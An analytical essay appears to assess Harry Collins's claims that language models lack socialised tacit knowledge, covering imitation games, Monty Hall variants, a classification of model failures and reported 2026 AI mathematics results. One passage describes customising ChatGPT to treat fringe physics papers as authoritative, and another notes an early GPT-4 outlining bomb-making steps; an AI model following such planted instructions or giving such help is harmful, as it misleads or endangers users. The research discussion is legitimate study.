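Collins's 2008 prediction has therefore survived only in the sense that these tests were less demanding than he requires. If a language model did pass a test that met his requirements, he would have to either say that the model was not embedded and give up the prediction, or say that learning from text had embedded it. But in 2018 he held that incremental progress on current techniques, which already included deep learning, would not embed a machine. To keep both claims, he would have to argue that language models were more than an incremental step.

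### The complaint about moving goalposts

In the 2021 paper, Collins acknowledges the complaint of AI enthusiasts that whenever they accomplish something magnificent, critics say it can't be the real thing after all. He agrees that something has gone wrong if critics do this continually, but he blames the enthusiasts. He thinks they should be the first to say what they have not yet achieved, as other scientists do. He gives the first detection of gravitational waves as an example to follow, because physicists spent five months looking for flaws in their own result before they announced it.

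This would make the debate more civil, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a critic can shift his standard however modest the people he criticizes are. Collins gives a better answer in the same paper when he promises to accept a machine that reaches Level III, because this names his target in advance. He also accuses enthusiasts of moving the goalposts themselves when they rely on tricks. A persona that wins by using slang and making mistakes is a plausible example.

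The paper sets no pass mark or minimum length for the demanding Turing test, and no rule for choosing the judges. (Collins refers readers to a chapter of the 2018 book for what such a test would look like.) Without these criteria, he could reject almost any result by saying the test wasn't demanding enough. He also describes Winograd schemas as a narrow class of demanding Turing tests, so by his own account machines had nearly passed one kind by 2020. He could answer this criticism by agreeing on the judges and the pass mark with an AI company before a test began.

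### Baum, Marcus and Davis on deep learning

Reviewing the 2018 book in 2020, Baum found it thin on AI techniques, especially the alternatives to deep learning, and noted that about half of its short bibliography was Collins's own work. Collins admitted in 2024 to a "pathological" number of self-citations, which he attributed to how his research programme is organised. Baum also thought it bad advice to make AI more like gravitational-wave physics, because AI has serious effects on society and AI researchers have paid too little attention to them. That is a good reason not to copy physics in everything, but it doesn't count against Collins's argument about intelligence or the habit of self-criticism he admires.

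Baum agreed with Collins's main technical argument, calling it "probably correct". The argument is that deep learning finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data, so it struggles when data is scarce or a situation is new, and it cannot master human language. It has held up badly for conversation, since the models that passed for human in 2025 and 2026 are deep-learning systems, and one of them did so in a language with comparatively little data. The LIGO prompts suggest that it has held up better for unfamiliar situations. But Baum never accepted that AI had to take part in society, and suspected that advanced systems could manage with limited interaction. That suspicion now looks better founded than Baum's judgment about deep learning.

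Baum recommended *Rebooting AI* (2019), by Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, for a fuller critique of deep learning. Collins admired the book but disagreed with its remedy. Marcus and Davis wanted to combine deep learning with older techniques, by giving machines a large stock of explicit knowledge about physics and common sense before they learned anything else. Collins accepted that machines might need some built-in foundation, such as the ability to recognise basic shapes, but he thought it had to be shallow, because different societies see the world differently and a machine that started with a full set of Western assumptions would be less able to learn any other. It would have a "stick-figure caricature" of Western scientific culture, which engineers would have to keep patching.

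Language models mostly support Collins on this point, because they learned to talk from examples, without a deep foundation of hand-written rules. But he also criticised Marcus and Davis for not discussing how to build a computer that could occupy the social spaces in which children grow up. The models became fluent without occupying those spaces, so their success also weakens his own alternative.

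### The referee and the red team

In 2024 an anonymous referee told Collins that his new paper was out of date before it was published. Collins had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it listed six books, including one that did not seem to exist and two whose titles were altered versions of other people's. The referee tried a later version and did not get these errors. The referee also said that newer models updated themselves continually, whereas Collins had described models as frozen once their training ended.

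Collins published his answer as the second part of the paper. He argued that one reply without errors proved little, because the errors might return on another attempt, or the company might have added a module that checked book titles and left the general tendency in place. The referee had not explained what mechanism had solved the problem, and Collins asked for that explanation. He also admitted that he was not up to date with technical developments, and wrote in a footnote that he wished he understood the transformer, the network design that language models depend on. He suspected that the referee was no better informed.

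Collins was right that one example proves little, but his demand for a mechanism is harder to justify. Knowing how a machine works would help to decide whether it does things as people do, but it isn't needed to decide whether the machine can do them. Collins accepts this elsewhere when he allows that a machine can reach Level III by a process quite unlike the human one. If a later model stopped inventing books under repeated testing, that would be a fact about its abilities even if the company kept the method secret.

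Collins then asked what right outsiders have to criticise AI. He answers that AI, as he understands it, tries to reproduce human intelligence, and that he is an expert on how humans acquire knowledge. He thinks outside critics should act as a "red team" that attacks the claims of AI's builders. He writes that it is useful for them to argue that the builders will "never" manage something without doing something else first, because everybody will have learned something if the critics turn out to be wrong. This defence works for claims about what a machine would have to match, but less well for claims about what current machines can do. By Collins's own account of expertise, a person who has lost touch with a field's specialists is likely to misjudge the field.

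Collins's example of a useful mistake is Dreyfus's prediction that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Dreyfus thought that grandmasters grasped the board as a whole, while programs worked through possible moves and replies, which multiply too fast for any computer to follow to the end of a game. But programs didn't need to look anywhere near that far. Faster chips let them look a little further ahead, and this, combined with a way of estimating the strength of a position, was enough to beat anyone. Collins says that Dreyfus was "not as wrong as it appears", because he argued from what people knew at the time and helped them see that the winning machine did not play like a human.

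If the comparison with Dreyfus holds, it counts against Collins's prediction. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play chess, but he was wrong to infer that a machine had to play the same way to win. Similarly, Collins could be right that people become fluent through socialisation but wrong that a machine must do so to pass a demanding test. Critics of AI can learn from that kind of mistake only if they say beforehand what result would prove them wrong.

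Collins and Thorne now sound more cautious, calling themselves "analysts not prophets" and accepting that developments nobody can foresee could undermine their arguments. Yet they also write that language-model technology "is not going to exceed human understanding". This is still a prediction, and a less careful one than Collins made in 2008, which he qualified with an "unless".

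## Whether learning from text can count as socialisation

Collins holds that language models succeed because they come nearer to socialisation than earlier AI did. Older programs relied on rules that people typed in, while a neural network learns from what people have written, which Collins thinks is much more like the way a child picks up a language. If he is right, how near language models can come to socialisation depends on what reading leaves out.

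Collins divides human socialisation into three stages. Primary socialisation happens in the family, where a child learns to speak and acquires basic moral concepts. Secondary socialisation happens at school, where the child learns written language. Tertiary socialisation happens in universities, apprenticeships and specialised jobs. A language model misses the primary stage and starts most of the way through the secondary stage, with the internet as its only source.

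Families matter to Collins because they are small, trusting groups whose members describe the world in the same way. If a parent called a rattle a dummy one day and a dog the next, the child would never learn to name anything. Collins speculates that the child also gets its first idea of truth from the family, by learning that the thing really is a rattle. The internet, by contrast, offers every possible opinion. A model can learn fluent English from it because nearly all the writers are fluent, but they don't agree about what is true.

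If nobody could learn a language from a source without stability, as this argument holds, then the internet must be fairly stable, because models learned language from it. Its writers agree about rattles and dogs and disagree mainly about contested matters. Collins can still make the narrower and more plausible claim that a model has had no upbringing to teach it whom to believe when sources conflict.

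Collins answers people who blame the models' faults on a lack of consciousness by imagining a conscious newborn baby who can miraculously read and who learns about the world only from the internet. He thinks the baby would form no stable picture of the world either, so consciousness would not make up for the missing upbringing. But the argument rests on intuition about a case nobody can observe, and Collins admits he has no idea how the baby would choose what to read. A model also reads vastly more than any baby could, so it has a better chance of picking up which sources tend to agree.

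### Socialisation after the fact

Before companies release a model that has learned from the internet, people write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts, and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, because it is meant to add after the main training what a child gets from its family at the start. In one of his examples, from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, an early version outlined the steps for making a bomb when asked, and a later version declined to help.

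Collins grants that adults correct children too, but he says children already have an idea of truth for the corrections to build on. He also describes the human feedback as a return to old-fashioned AI, in which people insert their judgements by hand. This is partly right, because people do supply the judgements, but the model extends them to questions that no rater saw. Learning from examples in this way is more like being brought up than being given a list of rules. Collins makes a stronger point when he asks who the surrogate parents are, since at the moment they are the companies that own the models.

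Collins and colleagues showed how an outsider could take over that role. They took ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, an online archive of physics from outside the mainstream, and loaded them into customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1. They instructed these versions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with other work. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On five questions about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the customised version scored at or near zero.

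The demonstration is a good warning to readers who cannot tell fringe physics from real physics. It is weaker evidence about the model's own judgement, because the model was following instructions, and a physicist who agreed to play the part could have written similar answers. The ordinary version's marks are awkward for Collins, because that version dismissed the fringe claims, such as a supposed link between the constant and the golden ratio, without having lived among physicists. Collins and colleagues explain that mainstream views dominate internet material on technical subjects. If so, a community's settled judgements can reach a model through text.

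### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026 Collins, Simon Thorne, Paul Newbury and Robert Evans published a classification of 13 ways language models fail. Three are failures of reflexivity, meaning that the model does not assess its own expertise before it answers. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Collins and his colleagues trace all 13 to where models get their information.

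Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes "classroom sensibility" as what people learn from an early age about when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know. On this account, models lack it and instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so.

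The response imperative is the more useful idea for settling the dispute, because researchers could measure it by asking questions that have no answer and counting how often a model answers anyway. If retrospective training lowered that rate to the level of educated adults, primary socialisation would look less necessary. The classification gives one example of each failure, which shows that the failure happens but not how often. It is also hard to see why a lack of social life would cause all six kinds of technical mistake.

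### Bringing up a machine

Collins suggests that a machine could go through the missing stage if it were "brought up" in a family, much as researchers once tried to teach language to the chimpanzees Washoe and Nim Chimpsky. The machine would have to understand speech and recognise objects at least as well as a physically disabled child, and he wrote in 2024 that this no longer seemed beyond future technology. Collins thinks computers are more promising than the chimpanzees, which did not get far, probably because they had the wrong brains and anatomy for speech.

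Collins and Thorne imagine placing a language model among gravitational-wave physicists, so that it could learn from their talk as Collins did. They think it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before the specialism. But they say that Collins lacks this too, and he passed for a physicist in the imitation games. So a model with the same exposure might also pass, and passing is the test that Collins accepts. They also welcome the prospect because researchers could vary a machine's upbringing in ways that would be unethical with a child. But they warn that if models learned continually from unrestricted speech, there would be too much material for anyone to correct afterwards.

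These concessions make the barrier a practical one. Collins and Thorne even count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation if the people involved already know each other face to face. Much of what a model lacks may therefore exist in writing that outsiders never see.

### How physicists dismiss a fringe paper

To show what private talk contributes, Collins and Thorne go back to a study from 2014. Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, in which the light travels through a vacuum. A physics professor had written the paper, and one of the physicists called it professionally done, but the physicists decided not to follow it up.

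Their reasons included the paper's style, its unfamiliar journal and author, the author's thin record, and a circle of authors who mostly cited each other. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, which physicists had long since stopped taking seriously. Collins added that their training had directed their attention elsewhere. He and Thorne consider almost all of this knowledge tacit, and say that physicists learn it by talking in small groups that language models cannot join.

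Several of the reasons are less tacit than that. Anyone can look up an author's record or find out whether specialists cite a journal, and once the physicists had stated their reasons, a programmer could use them. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" in written sources. They argue more convincingly that a model that ignored whatever was statistically unusual would also ignore every radical new idea, whereas the physicists knew they might be missing an unknown Einstein and sometimes gave wild ideas a hearing. Testing models on a mixture of new fringe papers and new unorthodox but serious ones would help to show whether they are worse than physicists at telling the two apart.

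### The Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne's main experiment uses a well-known puzzle. A game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. The contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door C to show a goat and offers a switch to door B. The contestant should accept, because A still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and B now has a 2/3 chance.

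In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. About a year later, language models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had corrected the models by hand.

But Collins also tried a version in which the doors were opaque and the goats defecated on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This is a bigger problem for them than they acknowledge, because probably nobody had published a solution to that version. They could reply that the solution to Fraser's version carried over, but applying a known solution to a new case is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

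In April 2025 they tried something new. A few survivors of an apocalypse play the game, with boxes in place of doors, and a contestant who has chosen box A sees a goat in box C. Should the contestant switch? All 20 language models on their panel recommended switching. The ten human answers that Collins and Thorne kept all considered that a goat, which gives milk and meat, might now be worth more than a car. For someone who wants a goat, the odds are reversed:

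| Choice | Chance of the car | Chance of a goat |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with box A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Switch to box B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Take the open box C, if the host allows it | 0 | 1 |

Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies but dropped four, two because they gave no explanation and two because the respondents had become preoccupied with disputing the original solution. These exclusions do not account for the difference between the people and the models. Even if all four respondents had missed the point, ten of the 14 people would still have noticed it, and no model did.

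A more serious weakness is that they explained the original puzzle and its solution to people before asking about the apocalypse. Someone who has just heard the answer to a puzzle will suspect that the questioner changed it for a reason, and the models had no such hint. The 20 models were also not independent of one another, since 14 of them came from four companies. The models' answers got the odds right but didn't take the context into account. The people noticed the context, though two of the ten wrongly thought that A and B were equally likely to hold a goat.

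That is still a real failure, of the kind Collins's theory would lead us to expect, but the models that made it are now more than a year and a half old. Collins and Thorne predict that models will get the question right within a year or two, for the same reasons as with the glass doors. Someone who thinks models are getting better at reasoning would predict the same thing, so a correct answer from a 2026 model wouldn't show which explanation is right.

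A fair test would put unpublished questions of the same type to both older and newer models. If newer models do better only on the published questions, Collins and Thorne are right. If they also do better on the unpublished ones, the models have improved in some more general way. Collins and Thorne are running a different test, in which they repeatedly ask a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism. All the models answered no in 2025, and Collins and Thorne want to see whether political pressure or many new papers will change the answer.

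They also describe a failure they call overshadowing, in which so much text exists about a familiar puzzle that a model overlooks a change to it. When Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o that the cat in Schrödinger's thought experiment was already dead when it was put into the box, the model gave it a 50% chance of being alive. Collins and Thorne note that the apocalypse result could be another case of overshadowing. If it is, the models failed because the puzzle was too familiar, and the result is poor evidence that they fail when a question is new.

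### New mathematics and hypernormal science

In their conclusion, Collins and Thorne make the much broader claim that language models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of question that the written record does not discuss. They also deny that models can do the original thinking that a PhD requires, as opposed to the literature search.

The results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions that involve three variables each. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with *n*. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, describes the running time of the model's algorithm as roughly

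exp(*n* / √log *n*)

√log *n* grows without bound, though slowly, so the exponent grows more slowly than *n* and the hypothesis is false. Researchers had built many other results on the assumption that it was true, so a machine that only repeated what had been written would have tended to treat it as true. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the refutation with no human input.

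Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed its validity the next day, according to Williams.

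Collins and Thorne could reply with their idea of a hypernormal science, one whose practitioners agree so completely about assumptions and methods that progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. Work in such a science is limited by time and resources and needs neither creativity nor persuasiveness, so they see no reason why machines should not contribute at the research front. Mathematics seems to fit, because mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof.

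The reply holds for the agreement but not for the creativity. The Riemann hypothesis had been a puzzle for 167 years, and lack of time does not explain why nobody had solved it. If Collins and Thorne call a field hypernormal because a machine has succeeded in it, their claim becomes circular. They would need to name the hypernormal fields in advance, perhaps by measuring how much specialists disagree about methods.

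A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog suggests a different explanation. In mathematics and programming, a machine can try something, fail and try again, because a computer can check the result. In laboratory biology, it has to work from tidied-up records that people made afterwards. The reader gives no data, but on this explanation molecular biology should be harder for machines than mathematics, whereas on Collins and Thorne's, which is based on agreement, the two should be about equally open to them. Collins's contrast between the internet and society also leaves out this way of learning, since a machine that learns from a proof checker relies on neither.

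Collins and Thorne's claim about new questions is therefore too broad, though none of this shows that a machine can take a person's place in ordinary social life, which is Collins's main subject.

### Different meanings of tacit knowledge

Other researchers use Collins's vocabulary, or words that look like it, and some apparent disagreements with him are about different things. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it doesn't store the rule explicitly but has an internal structure that makes it behave accordingly. He set three conditions:

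- The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Inputs with a shared meaning lead to their outputs through a common internal cause.
- Those inputs share some property that brings the common cause into play.

A network that completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" might have memorised each sentence separately, or one structure might be responsible for all of them. Researchers can test this by altering the network. Budding cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the tower in another city. The change carried over to paraphrases and related questions, which suggests that the answers have a common cause.

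Davies thought neural networks would fail his third condition because they represent a word slightly differently in each context. Budding answers that language models represent similar meanings in similar ways, and that similarity is enough. Budding therefore relaxes Davies's condition as well as applying it, and calls the evidence preliminary.

Collins could accept all of this. The location of the Eiffel Tower is about as explicit as human knowledge gets, yet a network can know it tacitly in Davies's sense. Davies's definition concerns how a system stores information, while Collins's collective tacit knowledge concerns which group the knowledge belongs to and how people acquire it. Budding's argument does count against the view that language models merely store remembered sentences.

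The word has a third meaning in research on management, where it refers to know-how that experts find hard to put into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o conversations in which mathematics tutors responded to children's mistakes, and had it write out the steps that expert tutors seemed to follow. Novices who read these steps came closer to the experts' standard than novices who read the experts' own account. (GPT-4o scored the replies, and human tutors checked a sample.)

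In Collins's terms, the tutors' know-how was relational, so he would not count it as a barrier to machines. But the experiment does weaken one step in his reasoning, because knowledge that experts have not written down can leave traces in records of what they do, and a model can learn from those traces.

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, apply Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge to a computer memory they designed. They find counterparts in the memory for relational and somatic knowledge. They agree with Collins and Thorne that collective knowledge is located in communities, and their memory has no counterpart for it. The comparison is an analogy, and two of the four authors work for the company that sells a version of the memory.

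Their more interesting use of Collins's idea concerns mathematics. They call a result "rootless" if people can check it but nobody understands it well enough to teach it or build on it. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who has observed that problems solved by AI often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than a human solution would. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". This gives the community an important role, but a weaker one than Collins and Thorne assign to it, because it begins after the machine has found the proof. Collins and Thorne hold that new knowledge depends on the community's talk from the start.

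Interactional expertise has a similar ambiguity. Its definition requires talking with practitioners, but the imitation games test only the resulting fluency. People who have this fluency have also talked with practitioners, but a language model could pass the test without having done so in the way the definition requires. Whether to call its fluency interactional expertise would then be a matter of choice.

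Collins and colleagues have some evidence that models would not pass. They asked a panel of models whether existing detectors could pick up a symmetrical "breathing" gravitational wave. Most answers were bland descriptions of how the detectors work. Some made bizarre suggestions that overlooked facts any insider knows, such as the fact that a large detector cannot be turned to face a different way. But the paper reports no human answers for comparison. A much better test would be to repeat the 2015 imitation game with a current model, new questions and markers who did not know which answers came from the machine.
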